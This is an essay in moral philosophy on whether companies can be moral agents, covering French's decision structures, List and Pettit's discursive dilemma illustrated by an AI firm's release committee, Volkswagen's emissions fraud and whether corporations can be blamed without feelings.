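French distinguishes aggregates, such as mobs, from conglomerates, such as companies, by whether the group can survive a change of members. In his 1984 book, he added that every conglomerate has three features that aggregates lack: a procedure for making decisions, enforced standards of conduct stricter than those outside the group, and roles that give some members power over others.

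In *The Central Distinction in the Theory of Corporate Moral Personhood* (1990), the philosopher Raymond Pfeiffer argues that these are differences of degree. French's examples of aggregates include the neighbours who, as people told the story at the time, looked on while a man murdered Kitty Genovese. Pfeiffer suggests that they might have had a rudimentary decision procedure. Perhaps a woman on the second floor did nothing because she saw a man on the third doing nothing. Perhaps everyone would have run to help if the strongest man in the building had shouted. The neighbours might also have enforced standards on each other and given some people's opinions more weight. Pfeiffer makes clear that he is speculating, but it is plausible that informal groups have some structure.

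Pfeiffer also questions whether companies clearly survive a change of members. Gulf Oil's retirees might say that it isn't the same company, and they may insist on this if a court has convicted Gulf of something shameful that began after they left. If they are proud of its recent record, they may say that it is the same company with new people. Pfeiffer concludes that the answer depends on the purposes of whoever is asking, so the company's moral status can't rest on it as a plain fact about the company.

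Pfeiffer considers and rejects the defence that a distinction can matter even when it is not perfectly sharp. However, French's 1979 argument depends on whether the group has a decision structure now, not on what happens when members leave. Pfeiffer allows that French's three features might be good criteria for moral personhood, provided that one accepts degrees of it. French can accept this, since children also become capable of having duties gradually, and nobody infers that adults have none. A large AI firm with a board, written procedures and thousands of staff would be a clear case of moral personhood if any company is, while three friends with a shared bank account might not be.

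Pfeiffer's most troubling example is a corporation in anarchy, whose confused staff ignore its procedures. It may lack a working decision structure, so on French's view it may not be a moral agent while the chaos lasts. A company could then lose its duties just when it had become most dangerous. A partial answer is that a company that still works properly can have a duty not to let itself get into such a state. Similarly, a man too drunk to drive carefully can be to blame for getting drunk before driving.

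### Whether acting intentionally is enough

Animals pose a problem for the sixth premise, on which anything that acts intentionally is a moral person. A cat that stalks a bird seems to act intentionally, but it has no duty to spare the bird. Danley raises a similar problem with a chess computer. He suspects that French has quietly changed the meaning of "intend", so that plants, animals and machines would also have intentions. Thomas Donaldson argues that acting intentionally does not make a company a moral agent, and Patricia Werhane makes much the same point with an imaginary company run by robots. Goto notes that critics have also complained that French goes straight from "intentional agent" to "moral person" without explaining what a moral person is.

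The critics are right that the sixth premise is false as it stands. It is harder to say what else a moral agent needs and whether companies have it. To have a duty not to endanger the public, an agent must be able to foresee risks, weigh other people's safety as a reason in its own right, and refrain from acting. Neither a cat nor a program that only plays chess can do all of this.

A decision structure might supply all three abilities. Engineers can send warnings up the organizational chart to the people who decide. A policy can make the safety of outsiders a reason against even a profitable release. And people higher up can refuse to ratify what a committee has approved. So French could replace his sixth premise with a narrower one, that anything that acts intentionally and has these three abilities is a moral agent.

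The drawback is that an organization chart and a set of policies would no longer be enough to show that a company has moral duties. One would have to examine whether its structure enables it to take warnings seriously and act on them. A company with no safety policy might still qualify if it could adopt one, just as a selfish person has duties because they are able to consider others.

This argument would not satisfy Danley, who thinks a company is more like a machine than an organism. In his view, humans design, modify and operate it, and a few of them control it for their own benefit. Warnings that travel up the organization chart are then like readings on a dial, and moral criticism should go to the machine's designers and operators. French and Danley could agree on every fact about how a company works and still disagree about whether the company itself weighs reasons.

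### How French revised the view

French changed his position in two ways in the mid-1990s, which Goto traces through a 1995 book and a 1996 paper. The simpler change was that he stopped calling companies "persons", because he had come to think the word caused more confusion than clarity, and called them "actors" instead. He argued that resembling a human being has no bearing on whether something qualifies as an actor. He still held that companies act intentionally and can bear moral responsibility. But the new word makes it easier to accept this without also giving companies the privileges and rights of a person, as the 1979 article had done.

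The larger change was to French's account of intention. In 1979 he had explained a company's intention as a desire combined with a belief. He later saw that this helped his critics, because if only humans literally have desires and beliefs, then a company's intention is either a metaphor or really the intention of some of its people.

French turned instead to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who explains intentions as parts of plans. People form plans, fill in the details, fit them together with other plans and sometimes reconsider them. A plan commits them to some later actions and rules out others. Much of what companies do fits this description. An AI firm that plans to release a model in spring has to reserve computing power, book testers and postpone other projects. It can do this through its decision structure, whatever any employee wants.

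Planning also gives a better account of the release that violated the safety policy. The firm had planned to finish testing first. The question is whether the committee had the authority to reconsider that plan and did so, or whether its members simply ignored it. If they reconsidered it properly, the early release was part of the firm's new plan. French still kept his double requirement, however. In a 1996 passage that Strudler quotes, he says that an employee's act is an intentional act of the company when it both implements company policy and follows the procedural rules.

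Planning also does not replace desires and beliefs as completely as French hoped. Goto points out that Bratman did not mean it to. On Bratman's account, plans narrow down the options, and the planner then weighs what remains in light of their desires and beliefs. A company that plans would therefore still need something like desires and beliefs of its own. French held that a company's aims are not the sum of its members' aims and may not even be those of its top managers. Goto asks who forms them, then, and how. French's structure explains how a company can recognise a decision as its own, but not how a group of people who disagree could arrive at a view that belongs to the group.

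## List and Pettit's argument from group judgment

The members of a company seldom agree about everything, but the company has to act on one view. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group cannot reliably reach such a view by counting its members' opinions on each question. The members have to construct one, and Pettit thinks a group that does this has a mind of its own and can be morally responsible for its actions.

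### What makes something an agent

Pettit explains agency with an imaginary robot on a table with half a dozen bottles. It has wheels, arms and eyes on stems. When a bottle is lying on its side, the robot rolls to it and stands it up. When all the bottles are upright, it does nothing. It sometimes fails, because a photograph of a fallen bottle can fool it, it cannot work in the dark, and it may knock a bottle off the table.

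The robot is an agent, on this view, because it has a purpose, represents its surroundings, and reliably acts on those representations to achieve the purpose. It only has to be reliable in normal conditions. Its mistake about the photograph even helps to show that it is an agent, since it was acting on how things appeared. Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023) contrasts such an agent with a sunflower that follows the sun. The sunflower also reliably produces a result, but it can adjust to only one simple kind of change.

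Some groups fail the test, such as strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a child from drowning. They act together, but nothing about how they are organised settles what they would have done if the child had been on a crumbling cliff instead. A company, by contrast, has procedures for deciding what to do in new situations, and these can stay in place when its staff change. An outsider can often predict how it would respond to a rival's price cut without knowing who works there.

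Some economists and lawyers reply that a company is just a web of contracts, like a market, and that people speak figuratively when they say a market "thinks" bank shares are too expensive. Pettit answers that this similarity does not show that companies are not agents. Trees and animals both consist of cells, but animals can be agents even though trees are not. A company, unlike a market, has a structure for making decisions.

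Human groups also differ from ant colonies because their members knowingly play their parts. *Five elements of group agency* requires only that members go along with what the group asks of them, even if they do so unwillingly, for the wages. This requirement partly answers Strudler's complaint about French, though an outside contractor may also knowingly do what the company asks.

The robot passes the test for agency and has no duties, so passing it cannot show that companies have duties. But companies can also speak for themselves, which is part of what Pettit means by calling them conversable. Suppose a company's officers sign a loan agreement. Shareholders cannot later say that the officers misread the company's intention to repay, because the officers gave the company that intention by signing under its rules, rather than reporting one that already existed.

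### A committee that releases what every member opposes

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes agreed that groups can speak and make commitments but, on Pettit's reading, thought they never have minds of their own. On this view, a group's opinions are its leader's if one person speaks for it, or the majority's if its members vote. Pettit agrees with Hobbes about the single leader but not about voting, because majority votes on connected questions can contradict one another, a problem known as the discursive dilemma.

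Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) describe a version in an employee-owned company. The employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure, such as a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable. For each condition, a majority thinks it is met, but every employee thinks one of the three is not met and so opposes the sacrifice.

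The same thing could happen at a frontier AI firm. Suppose a committee of three may release a new model only if the risk is under the firm's limit, the safeguards work and the benefit is large enough. The members judge as follows:

| | Is the risk under the limit? | Do the safeguards work? | Is the benefit large enough? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
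| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on the three questions and lets the answers decide, the firm releases the model, though every member opposes release. If the members vote directly on release, the firm withholds the model. If they vote on all four questions and adopt every result, the firm holds that the model meets all its requirements for release but should not be released. This contradiction arises even though each member is consistent, because a different pair of members makes up the majority on each of the three questions.

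It is tempting to think the firm should obviously follow the final column, since all three members think the model fails some requirement. But they disagree about which one, and each of them is outvoted on it by two colleagues. Either result could be the correct one. (Who deserves blame if the firm releases the model and it does harm is a separate matter.)

Such conflicts need not be rare. If all three members answered each question by tossing a coin, a majority would say yes to each question while a majority opposed release about 8% of the time. If each member had a 70% chance of saying yes to each question, this would happen about 21% of the time. Unanimous opposition, as in the table, would occur only about 1% of the time in the first case and 2% in the second. Real colleagues read the same reports and talk to one another, so their answers are not independent and the true figures could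 well be lower.

### The impossibility theorem

The dilemma might seem to be a quirk of majority voting, which another voting rule could avoid. List and Pettit proved that no rule of a certain broad kind avoids it. They assume that each member takes a view on every question, does not contradict themselves and accepts whatever follows logically from their views. They then set three conditions on the procedure that turns the members' judgments into the group's:

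- It has to work for every possible combination of such judgments.
- It has to treat all members equally, so that it never matters who holds an opinion.
- It has to treat all questions alike. The group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.

The theorem is that no procedure meeting these conditions can guarantee that the group's judgments are complete, consistent and closed under logic. It applies to any group of two or more people who have to judge at least two separate claims, the claim that both are true, and the claim that they are not both true.

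To see why this holds for three people, suppose one member thinks that the risk is low and that the safeguards work, another thinks only that the risk is low, and the third thinks only that the safeguards work. Then two members accept that the risk is low, two accept that the safeguards work, and two deny that both are true. Since the procedure treats all members and all questions alike, the group has to accept all three claims or reject all three, and it is irrational in either case. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, it rejects the denial that both are true, so it must hold that both are true while also rejecting each one separately.

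This argument does not assume majority voting, so it also rules out a two-thirds rule, for example. Mongin (2018) writes in *Judgment Aggregation* that other theorems soon superseded this one. According to *Five elements of group agency*, the later results show that a similar problem affects roughly any procedure that derives the group's view on each issue from the members' views on that issue.

Groups do hold consistent views, so they must give up at least one of the conditions. List and Pettit describe several ways to do this.

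Members can talk until their opinions converge. They need only agree enough to be able to stand in a line so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. With an odd number of members, the majority view then always matches the view of the person in the middle. The release committee cannot form such a line, because whoever stands in the middle is alone in saying no to one of the questions.

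The group can also take no position on questions where its members disagree. List and Pettit show that voting on *k* questions will never produce a contradiction if a claim needs the support of more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the members. The release committee has four questions, so a claim would need more than three-quarters of the votes, or all three in a group of three. The firm would then hold that it should not release the model but have no view on any of the three requirements. This may be a good rule for dangerous products, but List and Pettit point out that most groups would get very little done under it.

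A group can also give some questions priority, as the committee does when it lets its judgments on the three requirements settle whether to release. Or it can let one person or a few people decide. In principle, a group could also tolerate contradictions or refuse to accept what follows from its own views, but List and Pettit do not think either is really feasible.

The theorem shows that a group cannot always be consistent while taking its view on each question from its members' views on that question. So "the firm judged that the model was ready for release" need not mean that most of the people who decided thought it was ready. But the theorem is not about minds or agents, so showing that the judgment belongs to a separate agent takes further argument.

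### Whether a separate view makes a separate agent

In *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, Townsend (2013) doubts that inconsistent votes are always a problem for a group. He imagines a television station that asks three viewers whether Olympic diving should replace *Game of Thrones* or *Mad Men* one evening. Most want the diving to replace one of the programmes, but most want to keep *Game of Thrones* and most want to keep *Mad Men*. The station has a scheduling problem, but nobody is irrational, because nobody holds all three majority views. By the same reasoning, the release committee's votes show a failure of rationality only if the committee is already a single agent that ought to be consistent, which is what Pettit wants to prove.

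Townsend concedes that Pettit has a reply. Unlike the viewers, committee members share a purpose, and each wants it achieved. They cannot both release a model and hold it back, so each has a reason to want the committee's decisions to be consistent. They have this reason as individuals, and it does not assume that the committee is already an agent.

Townsend also worries that the members have to set up a way of reasoning as a group. If the group itself does this, it must be an agent before it can become one. He tentatively suggests that it may also matter whether other people treat the group as a person. But the people on the beach acted together without being a group agent, so people could also adopt rules for a new group together. Founders of a company can do much the same, and may even write its rules before it has any other members.

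A more serious difficulty is that a group can depart from majority opinion without doing anything much like thinking. The rule that votes on the three requirements settle the release is mechanical, and a very short computer program could apply it once the members had voted. Yet List and Pettit themselves show that a rule of this kind never leads to contradiction if the requirements are logically independent. So Pettit goes too far when he claims that any way of forming a group's views that is as mechanical as majority voting runs into problems similar to the discursive dilemma. If majority voting doesn't give a group a mind of its own, it is hard to see why this rule would.

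Pettit's case is stronger when a group keeps facing new questions. List and Pettit describe a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to increase defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If its members oppose such cuts, the party may have to drop one of its earlier promises. A rule that older promises always take priority would keep the party consistent, but it would be a bad rule because the older promise may rest on out-of-date evidence.

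Pettit recommends a "straw-vote procedure". The members vote on each issue and check the result against the group's earlier decisions. If votes conflict, they discuss which to give up. The release committee would notice that its vote against release contradicts its three earlier votes. Its members might then reexamine the safeguards and decide as a committee that B was right about them. The committee would then hold that the safeguards do not work, though two of its three members first voted that they do.

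This is much more like an agent making up its mind, because the group responds to evidence and to conflicts among its own commitments. But the departure from majority opinion is then only a side effect. A company whose members always agreed could still meet the test that the robot meets, and a group that formed its views by a strange formula might fail it. The dilemma does show that one cannot always infer a company's view from a count of its members' opinions.

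A critic could still say that A, B and C did all the thinking. All three might also agree that the committee's rules require releasing the model, though none of them thinks it is ready, much as a judge applies a law she would have voted against. Pettit does not deny that the members do the work, since he holds that a group agent operates through changes in its members' minds. He needs to claim only that the group also has a pattern of judgment and action, which can last when the members change.

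### Companies run from the top

Many companies may never face the dilemma, because one person decides. List and Pettit themselves say that in many corporate bodies the directors implicitly have the authority to keep the organisation's views consistent. If the head of an AI firm answers all three release questions alone, the firm's answers will be as consistent as that person's views.

Pettit's theory is less clear about such a firm. The firm may still track its surroundings and pursue its goals well enough to pass the robot's test. But *Five elements of group agency* concedes that a group under a dictator might just be an individual agent, the dictator, with extra power from other people's obedience. Saying that the firm endangered the public would then add little to saying that its head did, and the duty not to endanger the public might simply be the head's.

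Pettit thinks few organisations work like this. One reason is that those at the top can seldom decide everything personally. Suppose the head of the firm leaves the risk question to one team, the safeguards to another and the benefits to a third, and has a standing rule to release a model if all three teams approve it. She never looks at most releases. The firm could then judge that a model is ready even though neither she nor anyone else has formed that judgment. She could stop a release, but only if she knew there was a reason to.

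Authority also has limits, and List and Pettit mention that even in a commercial company the shareholders may revolt against the directors. A head who has to persuade a board, keep her senior engineers and honour her predecessors' commitments is not a dictator in the relevant sense. How far the argument applies to a company therefore depends on how the company actually makes decisions. It is strongest for firms that divide up the work of judging and have to fit the results together, and weakest for firms where a founder routinely overrules everyone else.

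### Pettit's three conditions for responsibility

According to Pettit, a group agent can be morally responsible if it meets the same three conditions as a person: it faces a choice that matters morally, can judge the options on their merits and can act on that judgment. He compares these to the traditional catechism's requirements of grave matter, full knowledge of the guilt and full consent of the will. The agent must be able to judge in light of what others can expect of it, and to do what its judgment requires for that reason.

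Companies clearly meet the condition about choice, because they face moral choices such as whether to release a model that might help someone build a weapon. According to the abstract of Pettit's *Responsibility Incorporated*, organised groups such as businesses and churches also routinely meet the other two conditions.

Pettit mainly argues that companies can judge moral questions because their members can put them on the agenda. A company forms a view about whether its safeguards work when someone raises the question and its procedure produces an answer. Someone could also ask whether it would be fair to impose the model's risks on people who will never use it. If the procedure can produce a group judgment on the safeguards, there seems to be no special reason why it could not produce one on fairness.

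This argument seems sound, but it depends on who controls the agenda. If any committee member can raise the question of fairness, the firm has the ability to judge it in a fairly ordinary sense, even if nobody has yet used that ability. If only the founder can raise it and he refuses to, the ability looks more like his than the firm's. A vote on fairness must also be able to affect what the firm does. If a firm recorded a judgment that a release was unfair but had no way for this to count against the release, it would meet the condition about judgment but not the one about control.

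Pettit has another argument for those who still doubt that companies can make moral judgments. Suppose a company announced that it could not judge whether selling toxic food is wrong. He argues that it would have to understand the word "wrong" to say this, so it would have the ability it denied having. But someone could truthfully label a vending machine as unable to tell right from wrong, and the label would show only that its writer has the concept. Pettit would reply that a company's authorised statements, unlike the label, express the company's own judgments. If they do, his conclusion follows, but a sceptic about corporate judgment is unlikely to grant this.

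A company might instead admit that it can judge but say that it cannot control its staff well enough to act on its judgments. Pettit answers that most companies that lack this control could establish it. An AI firm that has decided against a release can restrict who can publish the model, require a second person to approve any change and dismiss people who ignore the rules. These measures will sometimes fail, as careful people sometimes do, but control does not require infallibility. However, the engineer who would publish the model also controls that act, and those who think only people act doubt that the company can control it too.

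## The objection that only people act

The engineer who publishes a new model for an AI firm could refuse to do it, so there may be no control left over for the firm. Pettit takes this difficulty seriously and traces it to Pope Innocent IV and Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth century. In outline, the argument is:

1. Whatever a group does, individual people do.
2. Individuals control what they do, including what they do for a group.
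3. One act cannot have two controllers.
4. So a group never controls what it does.

One argument against group responsibility has three premises: individuals do everything a group does, individuals control what they do, and a group and an individual cannot both control the same action. It follows that groups never control what they do, so if responsibility requires control, they are never responsible for anything. Pettit accepts the first premise, since a company has no hands of its own. He also wants to keep the second, because otherwise employees could escape blame by pointing to the company. He therefore rejects the third.

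The third premise seems false of people. If a man pays a killer to shoot his rival, both control the shooting and both are murderers. But the two are separate people, and paying was the man's own act. A company does nothing apart from what its people do, so the example doesn't show that a company and its employee can share control.

### Boiling water and a broken flask

Pettit's reply uses an example from his work with the philosopher Frank Jackson. Water boils in a closed flask and the glass cracks. A particular molecule, or small cluster of them, struck the glass and broke it. But the boiling also helps to explain the crack, because if that molecule had not broken the flask, another one would have. Pettit says that the boiling "programs for" the crack. A company can similarly program for an act. When the engineer publishes the model, the company has already ensured that somebody would,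 by assigning roles and arranging for someone to step in when a colleague fails.

Szigeti, in *Collective Responsibility and Group-Control*, argues that responsibility requires a different kind of control. On Pettit's own account, the program causes nothing, and only the molecule or the engineer does. Szigeti compares the program to a criminal profile. Suppose people with a certain background are so likely to commit some crime that if one of them doesn't, another will. The profile programs for the crime in Pettit's sense, but blaming it would be senseless because it is only a statistic. Employees, unlike molecules, can also refuse, and a colleague who steps in when one of them does is making a free choice too.

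The comparison shows that the flask example is not enough by itself, since nobody thinks the boiling water was at fault. At most, the example shows that two explanations of one event can both be correct, one about the water and one about a molecule. To show that a company has moral control, Pettit also needs its arrangements to depend on its judgments. A criminal profile doesn't change with anyone's conclusions about the crime, but an AI firm that judges a model too dangerous can cancel the release and lock the files, and then neither the engineer nor her colleague will publish it.

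Szigeti considers a similar reply, that the group writes its own program. He answers that people write that program too, so the question of who has control arises again about the writing. He is right, so the flask reply depends on the argument from group judgment. The company has control of its own only if, somewhere in the process, its judgment is more than the judgment of whoever was in charge. The release committee whose rules led it to release a model that every member opposed might meet this condition, but a firm whose founder decides everything would not.

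Another option is to say that companies are causes in the full sense. On David Lewis's account, roughly, one event causes another if the second would happen given the first and would not happen without it. By this test, the mob that stormed the Bastille counts as a cause of its fall, and the company's decision counts as a cause of the model's release. But the engineer's act may not count. If a colleague would have stepped in, the model would have come out without her. Szigeti concludes that the company would then gain its control at the engineer's expense, the opposite of what Pettit wanted. He thinks treating both as causes doesn't rescue Pettit's position either.

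But failing Lewis's test does not excuse the engineer. A murderer is no less guilty because an accomplice was waiting to shoot if he missed. It is more natural to say that the engineer controls whether she publishes the model, while the firm controls whether anyone does. A firm with only one capable engineer can't make the release happen if she refuses, but it can still prevent a release, and that power matters more for a duty not to endanger the public.

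### Whose intention and whose body

Manuel Velasquez, a philosopher of business, argued in *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983), and again in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), that moral responsibility for an act belongs to whoever intends and performs it. In his view, a company does neither, because its employees form the intentions and carry them out with their own bodies. Velasquez thinks that people who talk about a company's intentions are only talking as if it had them.

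Velasquez can say that a general who orders a massacre, but kills no one himself, is responsible for the deaths because he intentionally gave the order and knew what would follow. The case would then not be a counterexample to the principle, which would require only that an agent itself do something that leads to the harm.

French would say that companies meet this requirement. On his account, the three executives' votes are Gulf Oil's decision, so Gulf has acted. Velasquez would answer that only the executives acted. His principle supports this answer only if an agent has to act with a body that belongs to nobody else, which French denies. Without an independent reason to accept this condition, the principle does not settle the dispute.

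David Rönnegard's objection to the idea that companies act through other people may supply such a reason. He argues that a company has no autonomy, because its members choose whether to carry out its policies and it makes no choice apart from theirs. One way to develop the point is to compare a company with a homeowner who sells her house through an agent. The sale is her act because she first chose to appoint him. A company can appoint someone only through a person who acts for it, and it did not appoint the first person to do so.

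A defender can reply that the founders decide whose signature will count before the company does anything. A person doesn't have to authorise her hand before waving it, and perhaps a company doesn't have to authorise its first officers either. This answers the regress, but an officer, unlike a hand, has a mind. A paralysed man who depends on carers for everything he does can still make his own decisions, whereas a company depends on other people even to decide. If its decision is always just some officer's decision, Rönnegard is right. If its procedures combine and revise what many people think, the result may be one that no officer chose, and the dependence looks less damaging.

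### Which group committed the Volkswagen fraud

Alan Strudler, in a 2023 article in *Law and Philosophy*, grants for the sake of argument that groups can be agents with beliefs and intentions, but he denies that a large corporation is ever such an agent in the cases that matter most. His main example is Volkswagen's emissions fraud, often called Dieselgate. At management's direction, engineers fitted diesel cars with "defeat devices" that switched on during official tests and hid how much the cars polluted. Volkswagen sold the cars, and the extra pollution presumably sickened or killed some people.

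Strudler's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If Volkswagen is an agent, it is a group agent, and some set of people makes it up.
2. Those people are either the managers or the workforce as a whole.
3. If they are the managers, then anyone who has blamed management adds nothing by blaming Volkswagen.
4. If they are the whole workforce, something has to connect ordinary employees to the fraud in the right way.
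5. Nothing does.
6. So whatever group agent committed the fraud, it was not Volkswagen.

For the fourth premise, Strudler imagines three pirates who capture a ship and enslave its crew. The pirates agree to sail south, and one of them turns the wheel while the crew scrubs the deck. The pirates may be a group agent, but the crew are no more part of it than the rats on board. Strudler likens most employees to the crew only in that they have no say in the important decisions and often don't know about them.

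Strudler then examines what might connect employees to the managers' decisions. Pettit suggests that employees commit themselves to standing behind what the company's spokespeople say. But an electrician at Volkswagen agrees only to do wiring. She could fairly complain if her boss told her to serve lunch, and she has not committed herself to a fraud that the managers concealed from her. Strudler thinks the same holds when the wrong is public. Someone who works for an arms manufacturer because she needs the money, and protests against it at weekends, has not endorsed its sales.

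French adopted Michael Bratman's theory of planning, but Bratman connects an organisation's members differently. In his account, a core of people share a policy of following the organisation's rules, while others go along with the rules for reasons that the core gives them, such as wages. Strudler objects that the outside contractor who trims Volkswagen's trees also goes along with the rules for such reasons. He thinks a marketing manager is different because she negotiates budgets and helps to decide what the company will do. So he accepts that some managers and the engineers they recruited may have formed a group agent, and that a big firm may contain several such agents. He doubts that the voice German law gives workers in running their companies amounts to much control.

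Strudler is persuasive about the electrician, but his third premise is weak because "management" is ambiguous. It can mean either the particular people who ran Volkswagen in a given year or the managing body, which has rules and offices, controls the company's money and factories, and makes its contracts. The managing body can remain even if every manager is replaced. If that body is a group agent, it seems reasonable to call it Volkswagen, much as we say that a country declared war even though most of its citizens had no part in the decision. Strudler would then have shown who belongs to the agent, not that "Volkswagen committed fraud" is false. Blaming the body would also differ from blaming each manager, though whether it would add anything is a separate question.

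A blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre, *Are corporations moral agents* (2015), treats Volkswagen as a group agent that might be reformed. It suggests that if a company breaks the law partly because it always puts beating its competitors above its legal and moral duties, then perhaps the state may force it to consider the environment explicitly. Such priorities could survive the dismissal of every guilty manager. But being open to reform doesn't prove that a company is an agent, since a car can be repaired and isn't one. Strudler wants to end the criminal prosecution of corporations, but he would still let courts make Volkswagen pay from company funds, on the ground that shareholders accept this risk when they invest.

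### Agents of a limited kind

Some philosophers accept much of the objection and still think companies can be responsible. Werhane, in *Corporate Moral Agency and the Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2015), agrees that a company cannot literally act and is not a moral person, but calls it a secondary moral agent. When people act on its behalf and in line with its goals, their acts count as the company's, and often nobody can divide the result among them. The company can take moral considerations into account only if its people bring them in.

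Werhane uses BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which killed 11 workers, to explain why the law treats companies as persons. Hyundai had built the rig, Transocean owned and operated it, and BP leased it. Thousands of people played some part in its construction and safety, and no one can trace everyone at fault. An individualist can accept all of this, because failing to find the culprits doesn't show that any fault belongs to no individual. The missing safety job at P&O is a better candidate for such a fault.

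Thomas Donaldson holds that companies are moral agents but not moral persons. In *Corporations and Morality* (1982), he requires that a company be able to use moral reasons in its decisions, and that its decision-making be able to control both its actions and its policies and rules. These conditions are well suited to a duty not to endanger the public. A company that can weigh public safety but can't change a bonus scheme that rewards haste would fail the second condition. Donaldson does not require the company to resemble a human being in other ways, so he can accept that it has no body or personal life. He still has to answer Velasquez and Rönnegard, who would say that only the company's people use moral reasons.

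Smiley, in *From Moral Agency to Collective Wrongs*, goes further and concedes that groups have no minds and cannot intend anything, but denies that this settles whether they are responsible. She argues that the demand for a free or intentional act of will comes from a Kantian idea of blame, which treats guilt as a fact about the agent's will that doesn't depend on how any community actually blames people. Other traditions have understood blame differently. She proposes asking whether something about the group itself, such as its structure or ethos, was to blame for the harm. She requires that the group be able to coordinate its members so that together they bring about the harm, and that the members could not have done so without the group.

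One of Smiley's examples is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Particular executives carried out the fraud and might well have cheated anywhere, but she thinks this fraud would have been impossible without the company's accounting practices and secretive administration. A group that is responsible in this way may deserve to pay reparations, be restructured or, in extreme cases, be abolished.

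Smiley's account explains well how a company can be a proper target of criticism when no one planned the harm, but it is less helpful about duties. It starts from harm that has already happened, so it would not cover the ferry crossings that P&O completed safely with no reliable check on the doors. One could extend it to cover producing risks, but a duty is supposed to guide whoever has it, and something without a mind cannot notice a requirement and act on it. If companies are as Smiley describes them, it would be more accurate to say that their people have a duty to organise them safely.

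One can also set aside the question of agency and blame companies because doing so is useful. Smiley attributes the general idea to utilitarians such as J. J. C. Smart and Richard Brandt, who justify blame by its effects on behaviour. If condemning an AI firm for a reckless release makes it and its rivals more careful, that is a good reason to condemn it. But that reason would hold even if the condemnation were false, so it cannot show that the firm had a duty. Smiley also notes that blame may lose its power to influence people once they think of it as a tool. A firm that knows its critics are only trying to change its incentives can treat their anger as just another business consideration.

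### Whether duties would bring rights

Some people resist the idea that companies are moral agents because it might imply that companies also have moral rights, including rights to speak freely and to influence elections. Werhane raises this worry about the United Nations' Guiding Principles of 2011, under which businesses have a responsibility to respect human rights. She thinks responsibilities and rights are reciprocal, so companies that must respect people's rights have some claim to rights in return.

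She answers that secondary agents have only secondary rights, which derive from the rights of individuals and never take precedence over them. These rights should not exceed an individual's, and they should cover a company's economic business but not politics. On this basis she criticises *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision in which the US Supreme Court allowed companies to pay for political campaigning on a scale few individuals could match.

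Werhane may concede more than she needs to. She argues for reciprocity on the ground that anyone who claims a right, such as free speech, has to respect the same right in others. This shows that having rights brings duties, but not that whatever has duties must also have rights, and the worry depends on that second claim. Donaldson rejects it, because he thinks companies have to answer for what they do even though they have no moral rights. His view seems plausible if rights protect beings whose lives can go well or badly for them, while duties belong to whatever can understand and follow them. Babies have rights without duties, and companies may be the opposite case.

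More demanding duties can require extra powers, though. John Bishop, whom Werhane quotes, argues that an obligation to ensure human rights would require companies to have rights that only governments should have. Critics said that Shell should have intervened when the Nigerian government had the activist Ken Saro-Wiwa and eight others killed, but Werhane worries that an oil company which steers a country's politics is acting like a colonial power. A duty not to endanger the public carries much less of this risk, since it mostly requires a company to refrain from doing things, as when an AI firm holds back its own model, which takes no political power.

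American companies gained their legal rights without any agreement that they are moral agents. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court described a corporation as "an association of individuals", much as an individualist would, so denying that companies have duties would not have prevented that decision.

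## Whether a company can be blamed without feelings

Someone could accept that companies act and make their own judgments and still think it makes no sense to blame them. When we blame people, we usually want them to feel bad about what they did, and a company can't feel bad.

People get angry at companies. In April 2017, David Dao, a 69-year-old doctor, suffered serious injuries when officers forcibly removed him from a United Airlines flight. As Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm point out in *Relationships, Authority, and Reasons*, the airline made things worse by first trying to blame Dao. The public was angry about the airline's response as well as the injury, as if United owed Dao the kind of response a decent person would give. Perhaps people were mistaken to be angry at the company itself, or perhaps they were really angry with its managers.

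### Blame as a message

Much of the debate starts from *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), an essay by the British philosopher P. F. Strawson. Strawson observed that it may hurt just as much if someone treads on your hand by accident as if he does it out of contempt, but you will normally resent only the contempt. He thought that people expect some good will from one another and naturally react when it is missing: the victim feels resentment, onlookers feel indignation, and the wrongdoer may feel guilt. For Strawson, holding someone responsible means having these reactions, and it needs no theory of free will to justify it. He contrasted them with an "objective" attitude, which treats someone as a problem to manage, as we sometimes do with very young children.

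Resentment also includes a demand that the other person recognise what he did and respond. A woman who has lost her house to a hurricane may be furious, but she can't resent the hurricane in this sense, because it can't understand her complaint. So a defender of corporate blame has to show that a company is more like a person than a hurricane in this respect.

### The argument from guilt

The legal philosopher Amy Sepinwall thinks that companies are not fit targets of blame. Her argument, which Morrison and colleagues discuss, is roughly:

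1. Something deserves blame only if it is capable of guilt.
2. Guilt is a feeling.
3. Companies feel nothing.
4. So companies do not deserve blame.

Sepinwall gives two reasons for the first premise. One is that we blame people to make them feel guilty, and this discomfort leads them to behave better. The other is that blame is partly punitive, since it puts its target through painful self-examination.

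The first reason is fairly weak. If the discomfort matters only because it changes behaviour, a company that changes its behaviour in some other way has done what we wanted. The second is harder to answer. If a wrongdoer deserves to suffer a little for what he did, a company that can't suffer can't get what wrongdoers deserve.

Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess, in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017), in effect deny the second premise. On their view, a person who feels guilt recognises that she did wrong, and this moves her to put it right even when she gains nothing by it. A company can also record a judgment that it acted wrongly, keep the matter on its agenda, and adopt policies that commit staff and money to repairing the damage. They argue that these states serve the same function as guilt, whether or not the company feels anything.

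Björnsson and Hess's substitute for guilt may be good enough for companies, since companies are more like strangers than friends. Suppose a driver who injured you could feel no guilt, but he admitted his fault, paid your medical bills and stopped driving at night. You might think something was missing, and you would want more from a close friend, but you would have most of what you could reasonably demand from a stranger.

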